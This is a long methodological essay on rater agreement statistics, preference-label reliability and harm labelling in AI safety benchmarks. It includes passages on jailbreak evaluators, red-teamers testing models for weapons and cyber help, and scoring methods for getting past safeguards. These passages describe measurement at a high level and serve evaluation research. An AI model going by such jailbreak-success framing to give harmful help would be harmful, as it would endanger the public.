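In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa: "poor" for zero or below, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They recommended the scale as a guideline but acknowledged that it was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. On this scale, the mostly safe set has "fair" agreement by kappa, with an interval that runs from "poor" to "substantial". By AC1 its agreement is "almost perfect", but so would be the agreement between the two raters who read nothing.

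Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises relying on labels only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. These conventions come from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other material. They spread to language technology after Carletta (1996) urged researchers in that field to adopt kappa, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. Practice is often looser. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had an average alpha of 0.585 between their annotators and described it as "commonly regarded as decent agreement".

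A fixed cut-off for alpha also requires more raw agreement when one label is rare. With two labels, an alpha of 0.8 requires 90% raw agreement if both are equally common, but nearly 98% if only 6% of labels are "unsafe".

Showing that agreement is better than chance is a much weaker test, and Hayes and Krippendorff call it irrelevant to whether data are reliable enough to use. They recommend choosing a minimum alpha and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. For their newspaper articles, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.7 and 95% for a minimum of 0.8. Reporting this probability is better than using a label such as "substantial", though their figures come from the resampling method that Zapf and colleagues found understates uncertainty.

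The minimum acceptable agreement should depend on what the labels are for. Suppose the same rater is stricter in all 8 disagreements in the balanced set. Kappa is still 0.84, above every usual cut-off, but one rater finds 54% of responses unsafe and the other 46%. This level of agreement is too low if the benchmark compares models a few points apart and a different person labelled each model's responses. In the mostly safe set, the same one-sided pattern gives harm rates of 10% and 2%, and kappa rises slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31. Hayes and Krippendorff criticise Cohen's kappa for this, because it treats each rater's habits as part of chance agreement. Publishing each rater's harm rate alongside the agreement statistic would show this difference.

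### What high agreement cannot prove

All these statistics assume that the raters worked independently. If two people discuss a response before labelling it, their matching labels amount to little more than one judgment. A team should therefore calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before any discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, and settle disagreements afterwards.

Training can have a similar effect over a longer period. Raters who have spent a week going through examples with the project's lead may have learned the lead's opinions along with the written rules. Some training is useful, since untrained raters may misunderstand the task. The team can check what the raters learned by giving the written guideline to new people who missed the training. If their agreement with the trained raters is much lower, the labels depend on something that isn't in the guideline.

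Hayes and Krippendorff also require that raters be "common enough to be found elsewhere". Three doctoral students from one laboratory may agree closely about what counts as dangerous chemistry advice or an offensive joke, and a panel of nurses or parents might agree just as closely on different answers. The students' alpha predicts how well similar students would agree, but it is not evidence about nurses or parents.

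A leading guideline is harder to detect because it raises agreement in every pool. Suppose it tells raters to mark as unsafe any response that explains how a weapon works. Almost everyone could apply that rule, and alpha would be close to 1, but a museum's description of a medieval crossbow would count as unsafe. A reader could check the guideline, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found released guidelines for only 34% of labelling tasks.

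Krippendorff points out in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti* that comparing labels with a trusted standard would be stronger evidence than agreement. For some safety questions, a partial standard exists. A chemist can check whether instructions would work, and a clinician can check whether a stated dose is dangerous. Even a few dozen such checks could catch errors that all the raters share.

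## Agreement in preference data

When preference labels are used to train a chatbot or as a benchmark's answer key, the result depends on who chose between the answers and whether other people would have chosen the same way.

### From a choice to a score

To collect a preference, a team shows a rater one prompt with two answers and asks which is better. Some teams also allow ties or ask how much better the chosen answer is. Others ask for a ranking of several answers and split it into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with raters ranking four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but all 36 come from one person's reading of one prompt, so the number of pairs greatly overstates the evidence.

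A reward model usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1.1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 75%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, applies the same formula to the chatbot itself and skips the reward model. Leaderboards that collect public votes often use the formula too, with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer.

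Random slips by raters shrink the gaps between rewards. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. If raters click the answer they don't prefer a fifth of the time, A wins only 77% of the votes and the gap falls to 1.2. With enough votes, A still ranks higher. Habits that raters share do more damage. If most raters favour the longer answer regardless of content, the reward model learns to reward length, and more votes from the same people only increase its confidence in that pattern.

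The vote count behind a preference pair is usually discarded before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. On a leaderboard, noisy votes make each chatbot's score less certain, and removing a few votes can swap chatbots with adjacent ranks, as a later section discusses.

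### How often people pick the same answer

The two agreement figures people still quote most often date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group who had produced none of the data agreed on 77.3%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues found lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

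With two options and no ties, raters who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. On the chance-corrected scale from the previous section, OpenAI's 72.6% becomes 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had better raters, because the studies differed in other ways. OpenAI had screened its contractors partly on how well they agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic compared two groups with different jobs and training. The answers also came from different models, and people agree more easily when one answer is plainly bad.

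In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, agreement was about 62% on which of two answers was more helpful and about 61% on which was less harmful. It was much higher, about 82%, on whether a single answer was safe. Many safety pairs probably contain two harmful answers or two harmless ones, and a rater who is sure that both are harmful may have no firm view on which is worse. High agreement on safety labels is therefore not evidence that safety preferences are equally reliable.

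The preference datasets in use today differ widely in how many people labeled them. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject of the prompt, and each rater has an identifier. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers. Huang and colleagues used 11,824 of its pairs and describe them as coming from "6 annotators", but six is the number of label positions in the file (first label, second label and so on), so the number of raters is unknown.

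*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of reward models, relies much less on votes. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and model judges did most of the labelling for factual and safety prompts. Measuring agreement between raters therefore makes little sense for most of this test. The trace from section 2 applies instead, and it leads to the people who wrote the rubrics and checked the judges.

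### Whether one person stays consistent

Only repeated items can distinguish a rater with a firm minority view from one who picks almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Both contain scores from 0 to 100 rather than choices between two answers. PRISM's raters scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms' raters scored how harmful a prompt was.

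An analysis of PRISM found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and in 136 of these (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. It also found that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few people with many pairs were mostly consistent while many others had only one or two pairs. A rate based on one or two pairs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the 20% is the safer figure.

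They then sorted by apparent cause the 44 cases in which a person had scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart.

| Apparent cause | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no real opinion (a "non-attitude") | 25 | 36.5 points | a routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| opinion put together on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
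| misreading or confusion | 4 | 31.0 | an answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 | agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% in the top row is a share of cases already picked for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that 57% of all preference labels are empty. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definition, which treats an inconsistency as a non-attitude when the content gives people nothing to have an opinion about.

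Nobody scored the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the test of consistency compared each person's scores on three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. Of the 281 resulting pairs of scores, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this person reacted to the wording rather than the meaning, though a single pair of scores could also be a mistake.

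More consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency pushes judgments towards leniency. Some of the difference could also arise because raters who use little of the scale have little room to be inconsistent. A rater who gives nearly everything 95, for example, will look both strict and reliable. A team that removes "inconsistent" raters may therefore be keeping people who barely used the scale, and should check how widely each rater's scores were spread before dropping anyone.

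None of this measures how often people reverse a choice between two answers. Someone whose score for a greeting drifts from 50 to 100 might still prefer it to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that many of these judgments are probably stable, especially when one answer is clearly better. Showing raters some pairs twice, some days apart and with the answers in reversed order, would measure how often they change their choices in a given dataset. Even 10 repeated pairs from each of 30 raters would give 300 tests.

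### Estimating each rater's reliability

Few datasets have repeats, so Huang and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing raters with each other. Their method, which goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that each pair has a true label (A is better, B is better, or a tie) that nobody observes.

1. Start with a guess at the true label of every pair.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the true one is A, B or a tie.
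3. Use these rates to work out the true labels again, so that a vote from a rater who is usually right counts for more.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

A rater's reliability is the average of how often they are right when response A is better, when response B is better, and when the two tie. The 227 raters in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8.

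Reliability here means agreement with what the other raters' votes imply, so a rater with a well-founded minority view gets a low number. With three labels, a rater who ignores the answers gets 0.33. A reliability of 0.646 therefore does not mean "right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing". Ties also affect the number a lot. Someone who always picks the better answer but never admits a tie gets 1, 1 and 0 on the three labels, for a reliability of 0.67. Many careful raters may be near the average only because they seldom click "tie".

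A few raters had estimated reliability below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Chance alone can produce such low estimates. If a rater is right 70% of the time and labels five pairs, there is a 16% chance of getting two or fewer right. With 50 pairs, the chance of getting 40% or less right is practically zero. A rule that drops everyone below 0.4 would mostly remove people who did little work, whether or not they did it well. It is better to set a minimum number of pairs before estimating anyone's reliability, or to adjust estimates based on few pairs towards the average.

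For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues estimated a reliability for each of the six rater positions in the file, from 0.479 to 0.699. They acknowledge that the positions stand in for missing rater identifiers, and argue that the positions differ systematically. But if a team calls in extra raters only when the first few disagree, the later positions will hold mostly hard pairs, and their low reliability will reflect the difficulty of those pairs rather than how reliable the raters are.

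Taking reliability into account raised the share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, because the method no longer forced a winner on many pairs where raters were split. Chatbots trained on the new labels did better in most comparisons, though often by only a point or two. The large gains came with one training method, SimPO, which had done badly on noisy labels.

### Experts judging research proposals

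Experts might agree more than crowdworkers, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on the hard task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

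Researchers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not help overall. Afterwards, their agreement with people outside the discussion was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. An AI model sorted 129 recorded disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 23% they expected different experimental results, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

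The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the gold label, so K is 1. Ten people took part in the study, but Baig and colleagues show in an appendix that only six supplied gold labels. One supplied 38 and another 27, so two people supplied 71% of the labels.

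In *TASTE*, the best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the gold label on 60% of 92 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so 60% is about 1.9 standard errors above chance. That would be borderline evidence of judgment for a single model, and it is weaker for the best of 19, because the highest score among 19 models guessing independently would be expected to be about 60%. The 19 scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, about the spread that guessing would give. Some of the models may well have some judgment, but the ranking doesn't show which ones.

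The pairs are not fully independent either, because they draw on 50 proposals and four of these appear ten times each. A model that happens to rate one of the four highly can gain or lose up to ten pairs at once, so the real uncertainty is larger than 5.2 points.

### Where the 77% for humans comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match the gold labels 77% of the time. Nobody sat the test to produce this number. In most pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore combined scores from different people:

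1. Take a pair in which the gold-label researcher preferred proposal X to proposal Y.
2. For X, pick at random one of the two researchers who scored it but did not discuss it with the gold-label researcher. Do the same for Y.
3. If X's score is higher than Y's, count an agreement. If it is lower, count a disagreement. If the scores are equal, leave the pair out.

This gave a result for 85 pairs, and agreement was 77%. Using people from outside the discussion was sound, because a discussion partner might have agreed out of politeness or because they had been persuaded. The team thinks 77% slightly understates agreement, since one person's 3 can be another's 4. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

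However, the human agreement figure is uncertain and may be too high. With 85 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 68% to 86%. The team removed pairs to limit how often a proposal appeared, and removing different pairs at random moved the estimate between 70% and 82%. It also measured agreement on the same ratings it used to show that its filters raise agreement, which tends to inflate the estimate. Without the four frequent proposals, which leaves 52 pairs, the human figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. The human lead is then 8 points, with a standard error of about 9.

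The human and model figures are not directly comparable, because a model sees both proposals together, while the human figure mostly combines scores that two people gave separately. Fable 5 got 58% when it also had to score one proposal at a time. The humans had 150 minutes scheduled to read and discuss 15 proposals. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that this came to about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that it was enough time to form a considered opinion.

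Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, two of the models that did best on general tests of AI agents when *TASTE* came out, matched its gold label on only 51% and 48% of pairs. This is some evidence that general ability does not carry over to this test. But these scores can't show whether the models lack judgment or the labels are too specific to the six people who gave them.

On 92 pairs, bad luck could explain a score below 50%, down to about 40%. A lower score would suggest that a model consistently prefers what the researchers disliked. The original results contain an example. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%, and hiding the question raised this to 47%.

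### The agreement ceiling

When people disagree about the right label, no model can match all the labels. Suppose 75% of experts prefer A to B and the gold label comes from one expert picked at random. The best a model can do is to choose A every time, which is right 75% of the time. A second expert does worse, because that person sometimes holds the minority view too. Two experts agree with probability

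0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

So a model can score 75% where humans score 62.5% just by picking the more popular answer, with no more information about the proposals than the experts have.

Real pairs vary in how contested they are. If raters agree with each other at an average rate a, and the gold labels come from single raters in the same pool, the best possible accuracy lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

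The ceiling is at the lower end of its range if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if every pair is equally contested. With Anthropic's 63% agreement from 2022, the ceiling is between 63% and 75%. With 77% agreement, it is between 77% and 87%, though this is only a rough guide for *TASTE*, where the gold-label researchers had to be confident and the others did not. A model that scores 80% on such a benchmark may have almost no room to improve.

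Taking a majority vote raises the highest agreement a model can reach with the labels. If three experts vote on each pair and 75% of experts prefer A, a model that always picks A matches the majority 84% of the time, while a single outside expert matches it 67% of the time. A paper could report this as a model beating experts by 17 points. Comparing the model with a second panel of three experts is fairer, because both sides then benefit from averaging. The second panel would match the first 74% of the time.

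A model can also pass the ceiling by learning the habits of particular raters. In *TASTE*'s main test, the prompt told the model to predict how one specific researcher would judge. When models also saw examples of the researchers' past scores, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, a difference of about six pairs. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that they often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. With enough examples, the limit would be how far each researcher agrees with their own earlier judgments, rather than how far researchers agree with each other. A high score would then be weak evidence that the model can predict anyone else's judgments, so builders should keep some raters, and not only some items, out of the examples.

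A benchmark that scores models against raters' labels cannot show that a model has better judgment than the raters. The model loses a point whenever it is right and the gold label is wrong, while a model that shares the raters' mistake gains one. A benchmark needs a standard other than expert opinion to show that a model is better than experts.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models using experimental results. A model designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem, and a fixed coding agent carries them out. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's result. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the expert (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the result from *TASTE*, which tests a different skill, choosing what to work on. Disagreement between experts doesn't limit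 the *TasteVal* score, but the result still depends on a small number of people. The eight tasks had 24 experts in total, and the baseline for each task is the best attempt among about three of them. A fourth expert might have done better, which would have lowered the model's factor.

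## Agreement on what counts as harmful

Teams use the word "harmful" for different questions, and agreement between raters depends heavily on which question they are asked. Published kappas range from 0.13 to 1.00. In BeaverTails, people agreed more often when judging whether one answer was safe, which looks like the easier task, than when choosing between two.

### Four questions inside one label

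Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog, and it confidently gives a recipe that wouldn't work. The request is harmful and the response complies with it, but the response gives no real help and would cause no severe harm. Two raters who agree on all four points might still label the exchange differently, one as "harmful" and the other as "safe", only because they disagree about which of the four the label refers to.

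Labels on prompts can't stand in for labels on responses, because a harmful request often gets a harmless response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the label on the prompt matched a human rater's label on the whole exchange for only 61% of 1,050 prompt–response pairs, a kappa of 0.24. These figures imply that about half the prompts were labeled harmful, and that the rater saw no harm in nearly three quarters of the responses to those prompts.

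In the same study, the first rater marked 161 pairs as harmful and the second marked 103. Given those totals, kappa between the two could not exceed 0.75, even if the first rater had also marked all 103 of the second rater's pairs. The model judge marked 163 pairs and agreed with the first rater more than the second rater did. The team then used this judge to label 42,000 pairs, so the published harm rates roughly reflect the first rater's threshold. On the human-labelled sample, the second rater's threshold gives a harm rate about a third lower.

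Aegis 2.0, a dataset for training models that filter unsafe content, mixes request and response in another way. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, had people label each conversation as a whole, so an "unsafe" vote could refer to the user's request alone. For conversations voted unsafe, the separate labels for whether the response was harmful came from three AI models. The team had chosen those models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels correlated with those of WildGuard, another AI model.

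Whether a response complies is the easiest of the four questions to agree on. Two raters for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted 100 responses into full, partial and no compliance and agreed on every one. They also agreed on whether a refusal was explicit or implied in 75 of 77 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Six raters for *SORRY-Bench* (2024) labelled 100 responses as refusal or compliance, with an average pairwise kappa of about 0.905. Their guideline settled most borderline cases in advance by counting only substantial content that directly resolves the request as compliance, and everything else, including nonsense, as refusal. Agreement can also be high on the broader question of whether a response is unsafe. Three trained raters for *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) judged 3,000 responses to 100 prompts and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83.

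Whether a response gives real help is harder to define. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six automated evaluators on two human-labelled sets that define success differently. In JailbreakQR, three raters marked each of 400 responses as a failed, partly successful or successful attempt to get harmful help, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and only a complete answer counts as a success. Mu lists its agreement as "NA", but an appendix to *JailMeter* (2026) reports three raters and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86.

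The labels in JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva are reliable by the usual standards, but the same response can be labeled differently in each. A response that gives half of a dangerous procedure is a partial success in JailbreakQR and a failure in JailMeter-Eva. Mu counts partial successes as harmful when reducing the JailbreakQR labels to two. An evaluator can therefore lose accuracy because it uses a different definition of success from the raters. The JailbreakBench evaluator, which gives a single overall verdict, matched 85.5% of the JailMeter-Eva labels, while calling every response a failure would have matched 78%. Mu also points out that the creators of each dataset had designed one of the six evaluators, so a dataset and its evaluator may share assumptions about what success means.

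A checklist can replace the overall judgment. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the points a useful answer to each harmful question must contain, 4.3 on average, and scores responses by the share they cover. The most successful of ten methods for getting past safeguards scored about 30%, although some had scored above 90% in earlier tests. Much of that drop comes from the stricter standard for calling a response harmful.

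Two experts labelled 700 responses for *GuidedBench* and agreed on 93.4% of them, but *GuidedBench* gives no chance-corrected figure. The ten methods averaged a score of about 13%. If positive labels were that common among the 700 responses, kappa would be about 0.71. DeepSeek-V3, used as the judge, matched one expert on 97.1% of responses and the other on 94.9%, so its measured accuracy depends on which expert is the reference. All raters work from the same list, so a dangerous detail missing from it earns no points from any of them. Six safety experts reviewed the lists, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

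In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the severity of responses on a five-point scale, with an alpha of 0.799. They disagreed most often at the harmless end of the scale, over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply. The three authors who labelled 1,000 responses for *Code Red!* (2025) had trouble with the same distinction because they differed on how helpful a reply must be before it stops being a refusal. They also overlooked short warnings inside long answers. A second reading would catch those warnings, but separating refusals from harmless replies requires a rule. Disagreement over that distinction changes the refusal rate but not the share of harmful responses.

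### Finer categories

Agreement usually falls when raters also have to say what kind of harm they see. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents using tools, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has three further labels, for where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent failed (14) and what harm resulted (10). Three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe records. They matched 82% to 86% of the gold labels for the source of the risk and 80% to 88% for the type of harm, but only 60% to 72% for how the agent failed.

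The number of categories can't be the whole reason, since the students did as well with ten types of harm as with eight sources of risk. The failure categories also overlap in meaning. In one record, an agent changed a patient's Covid status to positive without the required verification. The gold label is "procedural deviation or inaction", but "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" seems to fit about as well. Raters had to choose one main label, so an overlap like this can lead them to disagree.

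*ATBench* does not report how often the students agreed with each other. If each student departed from the gold labels independently, two students would have chosen the same failure category for a little under half of the records. If the students shared a different reading of the categories, they would have agreed more often, and the gold labels would reflect the minority reading.

A check of all 1,000 records showed the same pattern. Five of the authors corrected only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but 165 detailed labels on 129 unsafe records. They could see the existing labels while checking, which tends to reduce the number of corrections. Unclear categories explain only part of the models' low scores, since even the best model got the failure category right only 16.5% of the time.

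Merging categories raises agreement, but the team has to decide which ones belong together. Raters for Aegis 2.0 could mark an unclear conversation "Needs Caution", and Ghosh and colleagues later counted that label as safe. If two raters choose "Needs Caution" and the third chooses "Violence", counting "Needs Caution" as safe makes the gold label "safe", and only one of the three rater pairs matches. Counting it as unsafe makes the gold label "unsafe", and all three raters agree. Ghosh and colleagues describe both options and say the choice should depend on the product, since a gaming chatbot can tolerate more dark humour than a business assistant. Benchmark builders who reuse the data inherit this choice and should check whether it suits their purpose.

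### A kappa of 0.13

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 25 Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 21 safety resources. Only six came with an agreement figure for that language's own labels. For some of the others, the creators gave one figure for all languages together, or the agreement between a model and a person. In one dataset, a single native speaker per language had checked 20 translated samples.

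| Portion | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| AfriHate, Hausa | kappa 0.75 |
| AfriSenti, Hausa | kappa 0.66 |
| AfriHate, Swahili | kappa 0.55 |
| Political hate speech, Swahili | kappa 0.435, later 0.552 |
| PolyGuard, French | alpha about 0.47 |
| XTREMESPEECH, Kenya | kappa 0.13 |

For XTREMESPEECH, local fact-checkers sorted passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low kappa to these categories rather than to the raters. They argue that the fact-checkers knew the country, while the categories had been designed for comparing several countries. They add that agreement was highest where the language community had designed its own categories.

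This is plausible, but the six figures don't establish it. AfriHate uses the same three labels (hate, abusive, neutral) in both languages, but its kappa is 0.20 lower in Swahili than in Hausa, so something other than the choice of labels must matter too. The Swahili texts may be harder to label, for example, or the raters less well trained. In the Swahili political dataset, agreement rose between rounds of labelling, which suggests that practice or clearer instructions helped.

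The statistics also differ. The two Hausa figures are free-marginal kappas, which set chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of labels. With three labels, a free-marginal kappa of 0.75 means 83% raw agreement. If 80% of all labels were "neutral" and the rest were split evenly, the same raw agreement would give a Fleiss's kappa of 0.51. So the formula may explain some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.13, although no plausible correction would make 0.13 a good result.

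A team could separate the two explanations by having the same raters label the same passages under different sets of categories. Onuoha and colleagues found that several Swahili datasets reuse one pool of tweets under different sets of labels, so part of this experiment already exists. If agreement on the same tweets rises sharply under one set, the categories are probably causing the disagreement. If it stays low under all of them, the raters or the tweets should be examined more closely.

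Onuoha and colleagues also graded the gaps in each portion from "none" to "severe". One person graded each portion, which the team acknowledges as a limitation, and the team jointly reviewed the cases that person had flagged.

### The datasets side by side

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two people from their own project label 216 records of AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared how well leading models resist requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. They checked their model judge on 600 responses labelled by five red-teamers, people who test safeguards by trying to break them.

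| Dataset | N | K | R | Expertise | Agreement | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | up to 28,912 conversations | 3 or more | 12 | trained on the project | about 74% | majority vote |
| JailbreakQR | 400 responses | 3 | at least 3 | | alpha 0.823 | majority vote |
| JailMeter-Eva | 330 responses | 3 | 3 | | kappa 0.86 | |
| *GuidedBench* | 700 responses | 2 | 2 | domain experts | 93.4% | both experts' labels kept |
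| *LPS-BENCH* | 216 agent records | 2 | 2 | agents and agent safety | 97.2% | six removed |
| *ATBench*, student check | 50 unsafe agent records | 3 | 3 | graduate students in agent safety | 60–72% match on failure, 80–88% on harm type | gold labels already set |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 responses | 1, or 2 for 120 of them | 5 | red-teaming, no subject expertise | kappa 0.80 | first label kept unless the judge disagreed |

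For Aegis 2.0, N is an upper limit because 86,736 ratings, at three or more per item, cover at most 28,912 of the dataset's 34,248 items. Most of the remaining items are probably the 5,200 refusals that the team generated with an AI model.

The datasets shouldn't be ranked by their reported agreement. Aegis 2.0's 74% looks like the worst among the full datasets, but its raters could choose among more than a dozen labels, and Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether the 74% refers to the exact category or only to safe versus unsafe. Project leads also rechecked at least 15% of the work and sent corrections back, and raters revised their own labels between batches. If agreement was calculated after these steps, it would partly reflect the leads' views.

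Every dataset in the table has far fewer raters than the 123 in DICES. Aegis 2.0 has tens of thousands of items, and its 12 raters each supplied about 7,200 ratings on average.

### What raters without subject expertise can judge

The red-teamers for Timm and colleagues were not biologists or chemists, so their instructions did not require them to judge whether an expert would find a response correct. A response counted as harmful help if it was relevant and gave specific, usable guidance. For highly technical requests, it also had to be detailed and consistent enough for an expert to check.

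A layperson can often see whether an answer contains quantities and steps, so this was a sensible division of labour. But a fluent answer can meet all the criteria even if its steps would not work, and Timm and colleagues say they did not directly assess accuracy.

This matters most for the biology result, where the judge missed 20 of the 60 responses that red-teamers had labelled as harmful help (33%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 46%). In the cyber domain it missed 5 of 44 (11%). The judge may be bad at recognising dangerous biology, or the red-teamers, who probably know more about computers than about microbes, may have mistaken technical-sounding text for real guidance. A biologist could find out by reading the 20 missed responses and some of the 40 that the judge caught, without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, the 33% shows only how often the judge disagreed with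 the red-teamers' harmful labels, which may differ from how often it missed real danger.

Subject experts reviewed a sample of the more technical prompts, and they did not always agree either. They mostly found the biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear prompts workable and clearly aimed at misuse, but their ratings for chemistry and explosives were more mixed. The reviewers explained that a request with no stated intent can have a legitimate use. Training in chemistry helps reviewers judge whether a procedure would work, but it doesn't settle how much benefit of the doubt to give the person asking.

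### Rechecking only the judge's disagreements

At first, the judge for the *AI Security Leaderboard* matched the human labels on 516 of 600 responses, or 86%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses where the judge and the human labels differed, without seeing either the judge's verdict or the first label. They changed 18 labels, and with only two possible labels, each new label matched the judge's verdict. This brought the published agreement rate to 534 of 600, or 89%.

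The team rechecked only the responses where the raters and the judge disagreed, so the recheck could raise agreement but never lower it. If new raters, as careful as the first, had relabelled all 600 responses, the expected agreement would still be about 86%, because they would have no reason to side with the judge more often than the first raters did. Some disagreements would disappear, and new ones would appear among the 516 responses that had matched. The gain from the recheck would vanish if 18 of those 516 labels (3.5%) were also wrong. That is quite possible, because a kappa of 0.80 implies that two of these red-teamers disagreed on roughly 10% of responses.

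The recheck still helped find the judge's real errors. It confirmed 58 of 74 apparent misses, which are now better evidence than a single label would be. To get a fair agreement figure as well, the team could have mixed in 84 randomly chosen responses from the 516. If reviewers had changed three of those labels, about 18 of the 516 labels would probably be wrong.

The changes also varied by model. For GPT-5.5, which rarely gave harmful help, the first raters had marked 5 of 100 responses as harmful, and the reviewers overturned all five. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which often gave harmful help, the reviewers overturned 11 of 69 apparent misses. This fits the pattern from section 3, where a single "unsafe" label becomes less trustworthy as harm gets rarer. The leaderboard's main ranking doesn't depend on a few such labels, because an attack counts only if it works on at least 75% of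 the requests in a domain.

The 89% is also an average over easy and hard responses. The judge matched the final labels on 99% of the 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, nearly all of them harmless, and on 84% of the 400 from Gemini and Grok. The 84% is a better guide to how the judge performs when harmful help is common.

### What happens when disputed items are removed

Chen and colleagues' two raters agreed on 210 of 216 records. The team removed the other six and reported that its judge matched the human label on 202 of the remaining 210, or 96.2%. They describe this result as agreement with "unambiguous human judgments". If a third person had settled the six disputes, the judge would have matched between 202 and 208 of all 216 labels, or 93.5% to 96.3%. Removing the disputed records makes little difference here because there were so few.

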